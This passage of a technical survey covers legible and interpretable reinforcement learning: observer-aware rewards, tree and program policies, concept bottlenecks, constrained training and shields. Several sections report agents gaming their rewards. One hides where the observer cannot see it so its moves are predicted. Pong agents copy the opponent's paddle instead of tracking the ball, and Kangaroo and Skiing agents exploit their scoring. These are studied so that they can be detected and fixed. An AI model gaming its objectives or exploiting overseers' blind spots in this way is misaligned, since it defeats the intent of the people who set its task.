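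The calculation extends only one action ahead. The ordinary Q value is the expected return if the agent follows its original policy after that action, so the agent has no incentive to move somewhere from which its next action would reveal more about its goal.

Persiani and Hellström first tried the method on an empty seven-by-seven grid with goals in three corners. Under the ordinary policies, the agent headed for a wall next to the goal and then followed that wall. With α = 1, the agent chose the wall that ruled out the other goals, and for one goal it walked through the middle of the grid to avoid approaching the other two. They show these routes in plots but give no measurements.

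Persiani and Hellström's larger experiment used tunnels 12 cells wide and 200 long. The agent moves forward through a tunnel, earning 1 for each cell of its own colour and losing 10 if it hits an obstacle, which also ends the episode. They trained a neural network on 30,000 tunnels that each contained a single colour, then tested it in tunnels with patches of four colours. The first two rows of the table show the reward collected from each kind of patch as a share of the maximum available.

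| | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own colour | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Other colours | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Episodes without a collision | 99% | 95% | 96% | 95% | 92% | 87% |
| Observer's belief in the true policy | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

An observer who guessed among the four colours would be right 25% of the time, so the ordinary agent's movements revealed little. At α = 1, the observer's average belief in the true policy was 1.6 times as high, and the agent collected only 5% less of its own reward. The agent raised this belief mainly by avoiding other colours, which it had previously crossed because they made no difference to its reward. Each belief is based on a single action, so an observer who remembered earlier moves would do better.

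Persiani and Hellström report noticeable losses only at high values of α. That is a reasonable description of the reward from coloured cells, but the share of episodes ending in a collision rose from 1% to 5% at the lowest setting and to 13% at the highest. An agent that must both avoid people and show its intentions would need a stricter constraint on collisions.

Persiani and Hellström say that both the agent and the observer used greedy policies, which always take the action with the highest Q value. If the observer model were strictly greedy, any other action would convince the observer that the agent was not following the true policy, and the penalty would be infinite. The agent did change its behaviour, so the observer model presumably used graded probabilities.

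### Putting legibility into the reward

In *Guess what I'm doing* (2022), Faria, Melo and Paiva make legibility the reward itself. Their framework, the Policy Legible Markov decision process (PoLMDP), starts with several possible goals and the optimal Q values for each. The agent's reward for an action is the probability that an observer would assign to the true goal after seeing it:

r_leg(s, a) = exp[βQ_true(s, a)] / Σ exp[βQ_g(s, a)]

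The sum covers every possible goal g, and β determines how strongly differences in value affect the observer's belief. At the start of the warehouse grid, going left has a value of 5.90 if the goal is the charger and 4.78 if it is the dock. With β = 1, a robot heading for the charger gets a reward of 0.75 for going left, 0.50 for going up and 0.25 for going right.

The agent maximises the sum of these rewards, with later ones counting for less, so it can take an uninformative step now to reach a place where its next steps will make its goal clear. The reward depends only on the current state and action, so standard algorithms can solve the problem. An earlier method, the legible Markov decision process, also tracks how the observer's belief develops, which makes it slower to solve. Faria and colleagues report that PoLMDPs produce behaviour as legible as the earlier method's.

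However, the legible reward replaces the task's own reward, which now matters only through the Q values. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it is hard to guarantee that a PoLMDP agent will finish its task. They keep the original reward and add a bonus whenever an action brings the observer's belief closer to the truth:

new reward = reward + β [D(before) − D(after)]

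D is the KL divergence between the observer's belief and the true goal. In the printed order, the divergence is infinite until the observer is certain of the true goal. Reversing the order gives −log P(true goal), which is probably the intended definition. With the order reversed, an action that raises the probability of the true goal from 50% to 88% earns a bonus of 0.57β.

The agent loses the bonus if the belief later falls, which should discourage it from going round in circles to collect more. Liu and colleagues argue that a loop can't yield a positive total if the observer's belief is the same whenever the agent returns to a state, but they overlook discounting. If β is 1 and γ is 0.9, gaining a bonus of 0.57 and losing it on the next move leaves a net gain of 0.06. In their maze, where every move has a penalty of 0.1, the loop would not be worthwhile, but it could be with a higher β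 or a smaller penalty.

### Leaders that make their goals clear

Legibility usually reduces the agent's return, but a team can make up the loss if another member acts on the information. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that must meet at an exit only the leader knows. The leader's shortest route leaves two exits equally likely for the first five steps. The follower trails behind and takes a detour, and the pair need 18 moves in total. When the leader takes a longer but clearer route, the follower can use a shortcut, and the total falls to 16.

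*Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) tested the idea with pairs of simulated agents. The leader knew the order in which the pair had to complete a series of goals, and the follower used Bayes' rule to infer the next goal from the leader's actions. The researchers first trained both agents to maximise the team's ordinary reward. They then fixed the follower's policy and trained the leader on the PoLMDP reward, so that it learned to be legible alongside an ordinary partner.

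In the first task, the pair collected six food items, each of which took both agents to pick up. The researchers ran 250 simulations with each type of leader on each of seven grids, from 5 by 5 to 20 by 20. Followers of legible leaders identified the next item half a step to one step sooner on the grids up to 8 by 8, and about 8 to 17 steps sooner on the larger grids. Faria and colleagues describe these improvements as significant on every grid, although their p-value for the smallest grid, 0.08, is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Pairs with legible leaders also finished in significantly fewer steps on five of the seven grids. On the other two, they finished in about 38 steps instead of 39 and about 54 instead of 55.

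The second task was to catch seven prey that moved away from the hunters. On a 10-by-10 grid, pairs with a legible leader needed about 90 steps, compared with 113 for ordinary pairs. On the two larger grids, both kinds of pair needed about the same number of steps, roughly 135 on one grid and 315 on the other. Followers of legible leaders still identified the next prey sooner on the 15-by-15 grid, but this did not shorten the hunt. Faria and colleagues suggest that on large grids the time the leader spends signalling gives the prey more opportunity to cluster. They propose leaders that signal while the prey are scattered and switch to direct pursuit when clusters form.

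### Observers who see only part of the scene

*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) extends a framework by Miura and Zilberstein in which an agent's reward depends on what an observer believes. In the new version, the observer sees only some of the agent's positions, just as a warehouse worker may see a robot only when it crosses the end of an aisle. The agent knows what the observer has seen, so it can calculate the observer's belief and choose where to appear.

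In one maze, the agent has three possible goals, and the observer can see the agent only in a single row of cells. To make the agent legible, the reward is higher the more certain the observer is of the true goal. An agent heading for the left-hand goal crosses the row at its leftmost visible cell, then returns to that cell several times before continuing to the goal. In another maze, the observer notices the agent only half the time when it is in a visible cell, and the agent chooses a longer path with more visible cells.

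The table compares the legible agents with agents that take the shortest route. The score combines the legibility reward with a penalty for moving, and values closer to zero are better. The penalty is 0.01 per move, with later moves counting slightly less.

| | Legible agent's score | Shortest route's score | Legible agent's movement cost | Shortest route's movement cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-hand goal | −3.59 | −4.12 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
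| Middle goal | −3.10 | −3.56 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Seen half the time | −3.02 | −3.26 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

For the middle goal, the difference in movement cost corresponds to about 20 moves instead of 12. Most of the extra moves probably come from going back and forth to the visible cell. In the observer model, these repeated moves count as further evidence for the goal, because the model describes an agent that is heading for one of the three goals and occasionally makes a wrong move. A person who saw the same moves might conclude that the robot is broken.

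When Lepers and colleagues train an agent for explicability instead, they add random behaviour to the observer's list of possibilities and penalise the agent according to how likely random behaviour seems. This agent goes straight through the visible row to its goal, without trying to show which of the three goals it is heading for. Combining the two rewards might discourage the back-and-forth movement while still encouraging the agent to reveal its goal.

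Agents can also exploit the observer's ignorance. Lepers and colleagues rewarded an agent whenever the observer correctly predicted its next action, with no penalty for moving. The agent went to a corner where the observer couldn't see it and kept choosing "down". The observer predicted "down" every time, but only because it believed the agent was somewhere else. Adding a small penalty for each move made the agent go to its goal.

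### When the observer thinks differently

All of these methods need a model of the observer, and it usually resembles the agent's own decision-making. *The Mirror Agent Model* (Persiani and Hellström, 2022) makes this resemblance an explicit design principle. It describes the agent with a network of probabilities that connects its policy, the state and its actions, and gives the observer a network with the same structure, though the probabilities can differ. The shared structure makes the two networks easy to compare, with no need to translate between different kinds of model.

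In the tunnel experiment, the probabilities did not differ either. The observer used the agent's Q values and considered exactly the agent's set of policies. The measured gains therefore show how well a copy of the agent could recognise its policy, which may be very different from how well a person could. Faria and colleagues' followers were also programs.

If the model is wrong, the method can make an agent less legible. In the example with actions A and B, suppose the observer actually expects the rival policy to take A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. The agent gives up some return to take B because its model predicts that this will raise the observer's belief in the true policy to 0.8. Instead, the belief falls to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or 0.33. If the agent had taken A, the belief would have risen to 0.75.

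The observer may also consider possibilities that the designers left out. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) reports what people inferred from watching reinforcement learning agents at different stages of training. Some thought that an agent's goal was to learn about its environment, and one was not sure that it had a goal. If the observer in the example thinks the agent may be choosing between A and B at random, and considers this as likely as either policy, the observer's belief in the true policy is 0.3 after A and 0.4 after B. B's advantage shrinks from 0.693α to 0.288α, so an agent that ignores this possibility will sacrifice more return than the added clarity justifies.

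Persiani and Hellström (2021), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, argue that a robot should calculate legibility using the observer's model of the robot, even if that model is inaccurate. They acknowledge that if the robot's estimate of that model is too inaccurate, people may find its plans illegible, and the robot may have to explain itself. Their method avoids the problem by assuming that every plan has exactly one valid counterpart in the observer's model.

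A study tested the Mirror Agent Model on people, but with a robot that described its plan in words. Participants guessed the robot's goal much sooner when it mentioned the most informative actions first than when it listed its actions in order or in reverse. This supports choosing messages by their effect on a modelled observer, but it doesn't show that people can infer a goal from the adjusted movements.

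Dragan and Srinivasa suggest using demonstrations from each observer to estimate what that person considers efficient, although this is difficult for robot arms with many joints. They have also tried giving people time to get used to a robot's movements. Their preliminary results suggest that this helps when the robot moves smoothly and directly, but is severely limited when its movements are less natural.

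## Policies built from trees, programs and named concepts

An agent trained to be predictable or to show its goal usually still chooses its actions with a neural network that nobody can read. Designers can instead restrict the form of the policy, for example to a short series of yes-or-no questions, and let training fill in the details. People can then read the policy but may still be surprised by what the agent does when following it.

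In a standard test problem called MountainCar, a car in a valley has to reach the top of the hill on its right, but its engine is too weak to take it straight up. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) trained a small decision tree for a version of this task. Its main rule is to accelerate left when the car is moving left, and right when it is moving right. The car climbs the left slope, gains speed on the way down and gets a little higher each time. The rule is easy to apply, but a person who has only read it might not expect the car to start by driving away from the goal.

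### A program that schedules a factory

Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, trained programs to schedule factory work. Each job is a sequence of operations that need particular machines for a certain time, and the aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. Factories often rely on simple rules for this, such as starting the shortest operation first. The researchers' system, ProRL, learns a program that decides which of five such rules to apply at each step. One program it found works like this:

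1. If 1.00 + 0.79 LD − 0.84 AM + 1.20 AO − 0.84 JD − 1.84 ST is above 0, choose the job with the most work remaining.
2. Otherwise, if −1.11 − 0.24 LD + 1.66 AM + 1.35 AO − 1.98 JD + 1.46 ST is above 0, choose the job with the fewest operations remaining.
3. Otherwise, choose the shortest operation.

AM and AO are the shares of machines and operations that are available. LD describes how balanced the machines' loads are, JD does the same for the jobs' remaining times, and ST does so for the shortest remaining operation times.

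Suppose five of ten machines are free, so AM is 0.5, and the other values are LD = 0.3, AO = 0.2, JD = 0.6 and ST = 0.8. The first sum is −0.92 and the second −0.10, so the program chooses the shortest operation. If a sixth machine becomes free and nothing else changes, the second sum rises to 0.06, and the program switches to the job with the fewest operations remaining. A person can check this with a calculator, so the program is simulatable. But a reader can't tell from the weights why one more free machine should favour jobs that are nearly finished. Hu and colleagues themselves used a language model to put the program into words.

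ProRL searches for programs by randomly changing part of the best one so far, tuning the weights of each variant, and keeping whichever program produces the shortest schedule. It limits programs to a depth of four so that people can still read them. The table shows how much longer the schedules were than the best known ones, averaged over several problems of each size.

| Jobs × machines | Best simple rule | Network that picks rules | ProRL, 100 episodes | ProRL, 10,000 episodes | Conventional solver, one hour |
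|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.7% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 9.1% | 0.02% |
| 30 × 20 | 23.4% | 20.8% | 19.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| 50 × 20 | 16.6% | 16.7% | 11.9% | 7.1% | 2.8% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 4.2% | 1.0% | 3.9% |

The network had the same five rules to choose from and trained for 10,000 episodes, yet it did worse than a program trained for 100 episodes. Hu and colleagues suggest that the network struggled because the only reward comes at the end of the schedule. Networks that order the operations directly can do better on small problems, and the best of them has a gap of 6.5% at 15 × 15. ProRL trains a separate program for each problem, so these results don't show how well a program would handle a new set of jobs.

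### Why trees resist gradient descent

Random search works for programs with a few conditions. Neural networks have far more parameters and learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the result, then adjusts them all to improve it.

This fails for an ordinary decision tree. Suppose the MountainCar tree tests whether the velocity is above 0, and the car's velocity is 0.02. Raising the threshold to 0.01 doesn't change the result, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show which way to move the threshold. Raising it past 0.02 reverses the result. The choice of which variable to test is also discrete, because there is no halfway point between testing velocity and testing position.

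One way around the problem is to train a network and distil it into a tree, as VIPER does. Another is to train a soft tree, whose tests give graded answers such as "70% yes", so every state goes partly down every branch. Soft trees have useful gradients but are hard to read, so researchers convert them into ordinary trees afterwards. With both methods, the final tree is a different policy from the one that was trained.

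Marton and colleagues' method, SYMPOL, trains the tree that the agent will use. For each question, it stores a score and a threshold for every quantity the agent observes. When the agent acts, the tree asks only about the quantity with the highest score. It calculates

S = 1/(1 + e^−(x − τ))

where x is the observed value and τ the threshold, and rounds S to 0 for no or 1 for yes. For a velocity of 0.02 and a threshold of 0, S is 0.505, which rounds to 1. To calculate the gradient, the algorithm skips the rounding and uses the slope of S, which is about 0.25 here. It treats the choice of quantity in a similar way. The result is the gradient of a slightly different function, but it is good enough to learn from, and the policy is an ordinary tree at every stage of training.

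The critic is still a neural network, but it is used only during training. The tree is less stable to train than a network because changing the question at the top can send most states down different branches. SYMPOL therefore collects more experience between updates as training goes on, ending with 128 times the initial amount. Marton and colleagues used PPO, but *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes the method as compatible with any gradient-based reinforcement learning algorithm.

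### What conversion costs

Marton and colleagues compared the reward of each policy at the end of training with the reward of the tree that people would read. The two rewards differed by 2.5 to 3.4 standard deviations for distilled trees and by 3.1 for converted soft trees. For SYMPOL, they differed by 0.02, because its tree needs no conversion. The table gives average rewards on five control tasks, where higher is better, and the average number of nodes in each kind of tree.

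| Policy | Nodes | CartPole | Acrobot | LunarLander | MountainCar | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL | 50.5 | 500 | −80 | −57 | 94 | −323 |
| Distilled tree, depth 5 | 60.3 | 446 | −97 | −197 | 97 | −1,251 |
| Distilled tree, depth 8 | 291.6 | 476 | −75 | −150 | 96 | −854 |
| Converted soft tree | 16.5 | 128 | −205 | −221 | −10 | −1,343 |
| Neural network | – | 500 | −72 | 241 | 95 | −191 |

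SYMPOL's advantage over the other trees was largest in Pendulum and in LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft. SYMPOL roughly matched the network on three of the tasks but scored far below it in LunarLander. It did better in grid worlds, where the agent observes distinct objects instead of continuous quantities. In a grid world with a gap in a strip of lava, SYMPOL scored 0.95, the network 0.76, and the distilled trees 0.46 and 0.80.

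These averages cover only five training runs per method, with five test episodes each. The researchers also tuned SYMPOL's settings to maximize the tree's own reward, whereas they distilled whichever network scored highest, even if a tree could have imitated another network more easily.

### Cutting large trees down

Another way to get a small tree is to prune a large one. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves, the end points where a tree gives an action. Their algorithm runs the tree, counts the visits to each node, and removes a batch of the least visited nodes. If the reward drops too far, it restores the batch and tries removing only half of it.

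In a version of LunarLander with continuous engine control, the network scored 262 and the full tree 237. A smaller tree with 116 leaves scored only 138, but one with 32 leaves scored 206. A binary tree with 32 leaves has 63 nodes, about the size of SYMPOL's trees. The two versions of the task differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but this result suggests that small trees can land the craft and that SYMPOL failed to find one. The 32-leaf tree's score may be partly luck, since trees with 31 and 33 leaves scored 168 and 194, and results varied widely between episodes.

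On harder tasks, even trees with 1,024 leaves scored well below the neural networks. The tree for a simulated running cheetah scored 5,023, compared with the network's 8,898, and the tree for a two-legged walker scored 1,815, compared with 3,917.

Pruning a tree by visit counts is risky. Ringer and Tokic note that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, so the algorithm also checks the reward. But if a warehouse robot's tree had a branch for a pallet in the aisle, and no pallet appeared during the test runs, the algorithm could still delete the branch because the reward in those runs would not fall. They also acknowledge that the number of leaves is only a rough measure of how well people understand a tree, and that a large tree with clear questions may be easier to follow than a small one with obscure questions.

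### Reading a tree and finding the wrong rule

Marton and colleagues give an example of what a readable policy can reveal. They trained a SYMPOL agent in DistShift, a small grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent reached the goal every time, but its tree showed that it had learned only to follow the wall, by keeping an empty square on its left, and to avoid stepping into lava. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They then retrained it with random layouts, and the new tree showed that it had learned to recognise the goal and step into it.

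Neural networks trained on the fixed layout failed in the same way. Making the policy readable didn't prevent the agent from learning the wrong rule, but it let the researchers find the mistake before testing for it. They were already looking for a mistake in an environment designed to cause one, so the example doesn't show that someone who didn't suspect a mistake would have noticed it.

### From objects to relations to actions

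A tree is only as readable as its questions. If a robot steers by camera, a question about the brightness of a single pixel means nothing to the staff. Designers can solve this with a *concept bottleneck*, a layer of human-named quantities through which all information must pass before the agent chooses an action. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built Atari players with two such layers, which they call Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots. These agents choose an action in three steps:

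1. An object detector turns the screen into a list of objects, each with properties such as its type, size, colour, and current and previous positions.
2. Fixed formulas calculate relations from these properties, for example the vertical distance between two objects, an object's speed, or the point where the ball will reach the paddle.
3. A decision tree chooses an action from the relations and properties. To obtain the tree, the researchers first train a small neural network for this step and then distil it with VIPER.

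In the game Skiing, for instance, one agent steered right because the horizontal distance between the skier and the left flag was more than 15 pixels.

Before training, people can delete objects, relations or actions they consider irrelevant. They can also use a relation as an extra reward. Delfosse and colleagues call agents trained with this help "guided". The table compares the guided agents' average scores over three training runs with those of networks that learned from the screen image.

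| Game | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided | Network | Random play | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 210 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 23 | 161 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 0 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 52 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 68 | 20,182 |
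| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −17,098 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −23.8 | −8.3 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots perform at least as well as the networks in every game. This is roughly right, but the guided agent did clearly worse in Boxing. The networks can also score higher than they did in this comparison. In an older version of the games with fewer random disturbances, they scored 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo.

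Guidance helped most in Kangaroo and Skiing, where it included extra rewards. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but agents earned more by staying on the bottom floor and punching monkeys. A reward for moving towards the joey led them to complete the level. In Skiing, the researchers added a reward based on the skier's distance from the next two flags. Although this concept is easy to understand, the agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there, so the researchers had to add a reward for speed.

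### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

When Delfosse and colleagues examined the tree of an unguided Pong agent, they found that it chose its move by comparing the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They then discovered that the computer-controlled opponent follows the ball with a slight delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the opponent's height and the ball's was 99.6%. An agent can therefore return the ball by copying its opponent.

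Importance maps for the networks that had learned from the screen image did not reveal this. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected for a competent player. The researchers then made the opponent's paddle invisible but left it in play. Although the ball was still visible, both the networks and the SCoBots dropped to about the level of random play.

An unfamiliar image can confuse a network, but the researchers also used a version in which the opponent stays visible and stops moving after it returns the ball. Agents play worse in this version too (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, 2025). *JAXtari* (2026), a collection of modifiable Atari games, includes this opponent and one that moves at random, so other researchers can now easily repeat the test.

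To correct the SCoBots, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agents. The new agents scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play when the opponent was invisible, so they did not need the concept that the earlier agents had relied on. Rewarding the agent for keeping its paddle level with the ball also stopped it from relying on the opponent.

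Designers could make the same correction to an ordinary network by erasing the opponent from its training images, but they would first have to suspect that the opponent was the problem. Earlier saliency maps had not raised that suspicion. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a strong Pong agent that paid attention to little except its own paddle just before a winning shot, and attributes this to the game's predictability. Delfosse and colleagues came to suspect the opponent by reading the tree, then confirmed the problem by testing in altered games.

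Fixing one shortcut doesn't remove the others. Blüml and colleagues tested several kinds of agents on simplified Atari games, such as a version of the road-crossing game Freeway in which all the cars have stopped. People did better on the simplified versions in 13 of 15 games. SCoBots lost about 20% of their performance overall, the smallest drop of any agent tested. Colour changes hardly affected them, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops.

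### How much is readable by construction

SCoBots rely on a separately supplied object detector. In these experiments, the detector read the objects' positions from the game's memory, which a robot with a camera can't do. To imitate a worse detector, the researchers made it miss 5% of objects and added errors of about three pixels to the positions. Agents that kept the small network instead of the tree learned about as well with these errors as without them in every game except Kangaroo. But in a warehouse, a detector might mistake a stain for the charger. The tree would then send the robot to the stain, and someone reading the tree wouldn't find the mistake.

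People also choose the relations, and trees depend on them heavily. Without relations, the trees did worse in six of the nine games, while the small networks did worse in only one. A network can subtract the paddle's height from the ball's by itself, but a tree that compares one quantity at a time with a fixed threshold needs many tests to approximate this. Delfosse and colleagues say that maze games such as Ms. Pac-Man would need concepts for routes and walls, which the supplied relations don't cover.

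The final tree is distilled from the network but then replaces it, so the tree is the policy, not a post-hoc explanation of one. *Learning Symbolic Rules for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2021) also counts policies that imitate a trained network as a form of built-in interpretability. Its agent learned logical rules for the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge. This agent also needed a supplied description of the scene, with six named places and six hand-made predicates, such as whether a path connects two places.

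In both systems, people can read how the agent gets from named quantities to an action. Building a policy this way doesn't make it easier to understand how a detector gets those quantities from an image, and it doesn't guarantee that people chose the right quantities.

### Choosing the concepts

In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) automate the choice of concepts from a longer list. They consider a concept relevant if, without it, the agent would confuse states that call for different actions.

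They illustrate this with four states in a ring, pictured here as rooms numbered 1 to 4. The agent earns 1 for each step it starts in room 1 or 3 and nothing in the others, and it can stay or move to either neighboring room. The best policy is to stay in odd rooms and leave even ones, which the agent can do if it knows only whether the room number is even. With a discount factor of 0.9, its return averages 9.5 over the four starting rooms. If it knows only whether the number is divisible by 3, rooms 1, 2 and 4 look the same, so to leave rooms 2 and 4 it must also leave room 1, where it should stay. The average return then falls to 9.1.

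The selection algorithm starts with the Q values of an agent trained without concepts. It chooses a fixed number of concepts so that states that look alike under them have similar values. If ε is the largest difference in value between two such states, the agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in return. For the question about even numbers, ε is 0, so the agent loses nothing. For the question about divisibility by 3, ε is 1.9 and the bound is 380, which is useless because no policy can get a return above 10.

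In experiments, the algorithm kept a quarter of the available concepts. When the concept values were exact, its agents earned 159% more reward than those using the best simpler selection method in CartPole, 44% more in a simulation of insulin dosing, 28% more in a grid world and 5% more in Boxing. It did poorly in Pong with exact values, but did well there when networks estimated the concepts from the screen.

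These agents are only partly readable. A quarter of the 228 concepts for Pong is still 57 concepts, and the policy that acts on them is a neural network with two layers of 256 units. The algorithm also relies on the judgement of the agent it starts with. One of the Pong concepts is the opponent's height, which separates valuable states from poor ones almost as well as the ball's height does, and nothing in the method would make it select the ball's height instead.

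Researchers can test whether a concept matters by removing it. *Prism* (2026) applies this test to a Go-playing agent that assigns each position to one of a set of concepts. The agent won every game against a standard program. When it had to play at random in the about 15% of positions assigned to a concept labelled C16, it won only 51.8% of its games. The drop shows that those positions are important, but random moves there would hurt any player, so it is weak evidence of what C16 means.

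### Values that carry more than their names

SCoBots compute relations with fixed formulas, so a distance value encodes only the distance. In many other concept models, a neural network learns to produce the concept values, which can encode information beyond the named concept.

Suppose a warehouse robot calculates a value between 0 and 1 for "pallet ahead", and the staff's display shows "yes" for anything above 0.5. After training, when there is a pallet ahead, the value might be 0.8 if the robot is going to the charger and 0.95 if it is going to the loading dock. The display correctly shows "yes" in both cases, but the part of the network that chooses the action can use the difference to decide which way to turn. The staff would then wrongly conclude that the turn depended only on the pallet.

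Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that ordinary training doesn't prevent this *leakage*, because it only rewards each value for predicting its concept, which a value can do even if it encodes the entire input. Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. To tell a model that a concept is present, people commonly set the concept's value to a high percentile of the values seen in training. For the robot, that might be 0.95, so a worker who confirms there is a pallet could accidentally send the robot to the dock.

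Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty that pulls each concept's value towards a fixed target, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, whatever else the input contains. Like other forms of regularisation, this discourages leakage but does not rule it out. A stricter remedy is to round every value to yes or no before the model uses it.

One way to detect leakage is to compare a model's accuracy with that of the best possible predictor that uses only the true concepts, as *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) does. If the true concepts allow 80% accuracy and the model reaches 90%, the extra 10 points must come from other information. A model that doesn't exceed the best predictor's accuracy may still leak.

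In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues against eliminating leakage, because lists of concepts are almost always incomplete and a model without leakage then performs badly. For example, a model that doesn't have the concept "scales" will struggle to recognise reptiles. He proposes training models to give the right answer even after someone has corrected all their concepts, which allows some leakage but keeps corrections useful. He adds that an incomplete list can't fully explain a model's answers, whether or not the model leaks.

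If the list of concepts leaves out the destination, a robot without leakage goes to the wrong place half the time, and somebody adds the missing concept. A robot with leakage still delivers every order, so the staff have no reason to suspect that their display is incomplete.

Preventing leakage would not have helped the Pong agents, which relied on the wrong concept, the opponent's height, even though its value and name were accurate. Researchers count information as leakage only if it goes beyond what the true concept reveals, and the opponent's true height reveals where the ball is.

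## Imposing rules and verifying traits

People can find faults in a policy by reading it, but they may miss some. If designers already know what an agent must not do, they can state it as a rule, then either train the agent under a limit on how often it breaks the rule or install a program that blocks actions that would break it. Either way, they still need to check the finished agent, including in situations that did not occur in training.

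### Limits on how often something happens

The fixed weight λ of a penalty is hard to choose. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated agent to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy above a minimum 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With the marker requirement alone, every weight produced an agent that met it, and many of those agents also did the main task well. With the lava requirement added, only two of 49 combinations of weights produced an agent that met both requirements and did the task well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations produced an agent that met them all and did the task well.

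*Constrained reinforcement learning* replaces the fixed weight with a limit. Designers state how often an event may occur, and the training algorithm adjusts the weight, now called a multiplier, after each batch of experience:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured frequency − limit))

The multiplier rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent stays below it. The number η sets the size of each adjustment.

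In the warehouse, the shortest route to the charger passes a busy doorway and has a return of 5.90, while the detour's return is 4.78. Suppose the robot may pass the doorway on at most 10% of trips, and η is 0.1. At first λ is 0 and the robot always takes the shortest route, so each update raises λ by 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09. After 13 updates, λ exceeds 1.12, the difference between the two returns, and the detour scores higher. If the robot then switches to the detour, each update lowers λ by 0.01 until the shortest route scores higher again.

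In the long run, this robot takes the detour in nine updates out of ten, which gives the right average. But after any given update it takes the same route on every trip, so if training stops at the wrong moment, the designers get a robot that always goes past the doorway. The best policy within the limit chooses its route at random, passing the doorway on 10% of trips. Roy and colleagues note that constrained problems, unlike ordinary ones, can require random policies.

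They also found that a multiplier can grow too large. When they required the agent to never touch the ground, an impossible limit, and kept this up for 7.5 million steps, the multiplier kept rising and the agent's performance collapsed. They fixed this by scaling the weights on the limits and the main reward to always add up to 1.

With five limits at once, the agent obeyed all of them but did not learn the task. Agents that were also required to reach the goal in 99% of episodes met all five limits and reached the goal. In a larger world with buildings, tunnels and jump pads, an agent also met four limits, with a required success rate of 80%. Training took up to 50 million steps in that world.

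The comparison with fixed weights is slightly uneven, because each run in the search lasted 3 million steps, while the runs with five limits lasted 10 million. But the search over three requirements used about a billion steps in total and found no acceptable agent.

Like the averaged affinity penalty, a frequency limit doesn't control when the agent uses its allowance. An agent that spends 1% of its time in lava could touch it briefly many times, or it could avoid lava in 99 episodes and spend all of the hundredth in it. Roy and colleagues' agents also observed how often they had broken each limit so far in the episode, which could make such timing easier to learn.

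Constrained training is more like Maree and Omlin's affinity penalty than they suggest. They say that constraints are meant to avoid certain conditions and usually need expert knowledge of the state, whereas a prior promotes a behaviour and needs no such knowledge. But a constraint can also promote a behaviour, such as looking at a marker 90% of the time, and some constraints, such as a limit of one left turn in a hundred moves, need no knowledge of the state.

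### Shields

A *shield* is a program that blocks any action that could lead the agent to break a formal rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the inlet valve is open, and the outflow is always between 0 and 1 litre per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds. The agent's task is to save energy within these rules.

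To build the shield, a program treats the problem as a game against the environment:

1. It lists the possible situations, here the water level, the valve's setting and the time since the last switch.
2. It marks every situation that breaks a rule.
3. It also marks any situation in which every available action could lead to a marked one. It repeats this until it finds no more.
4. In each remaining situation, the shield allows only actions that cannot lead to a marked one.

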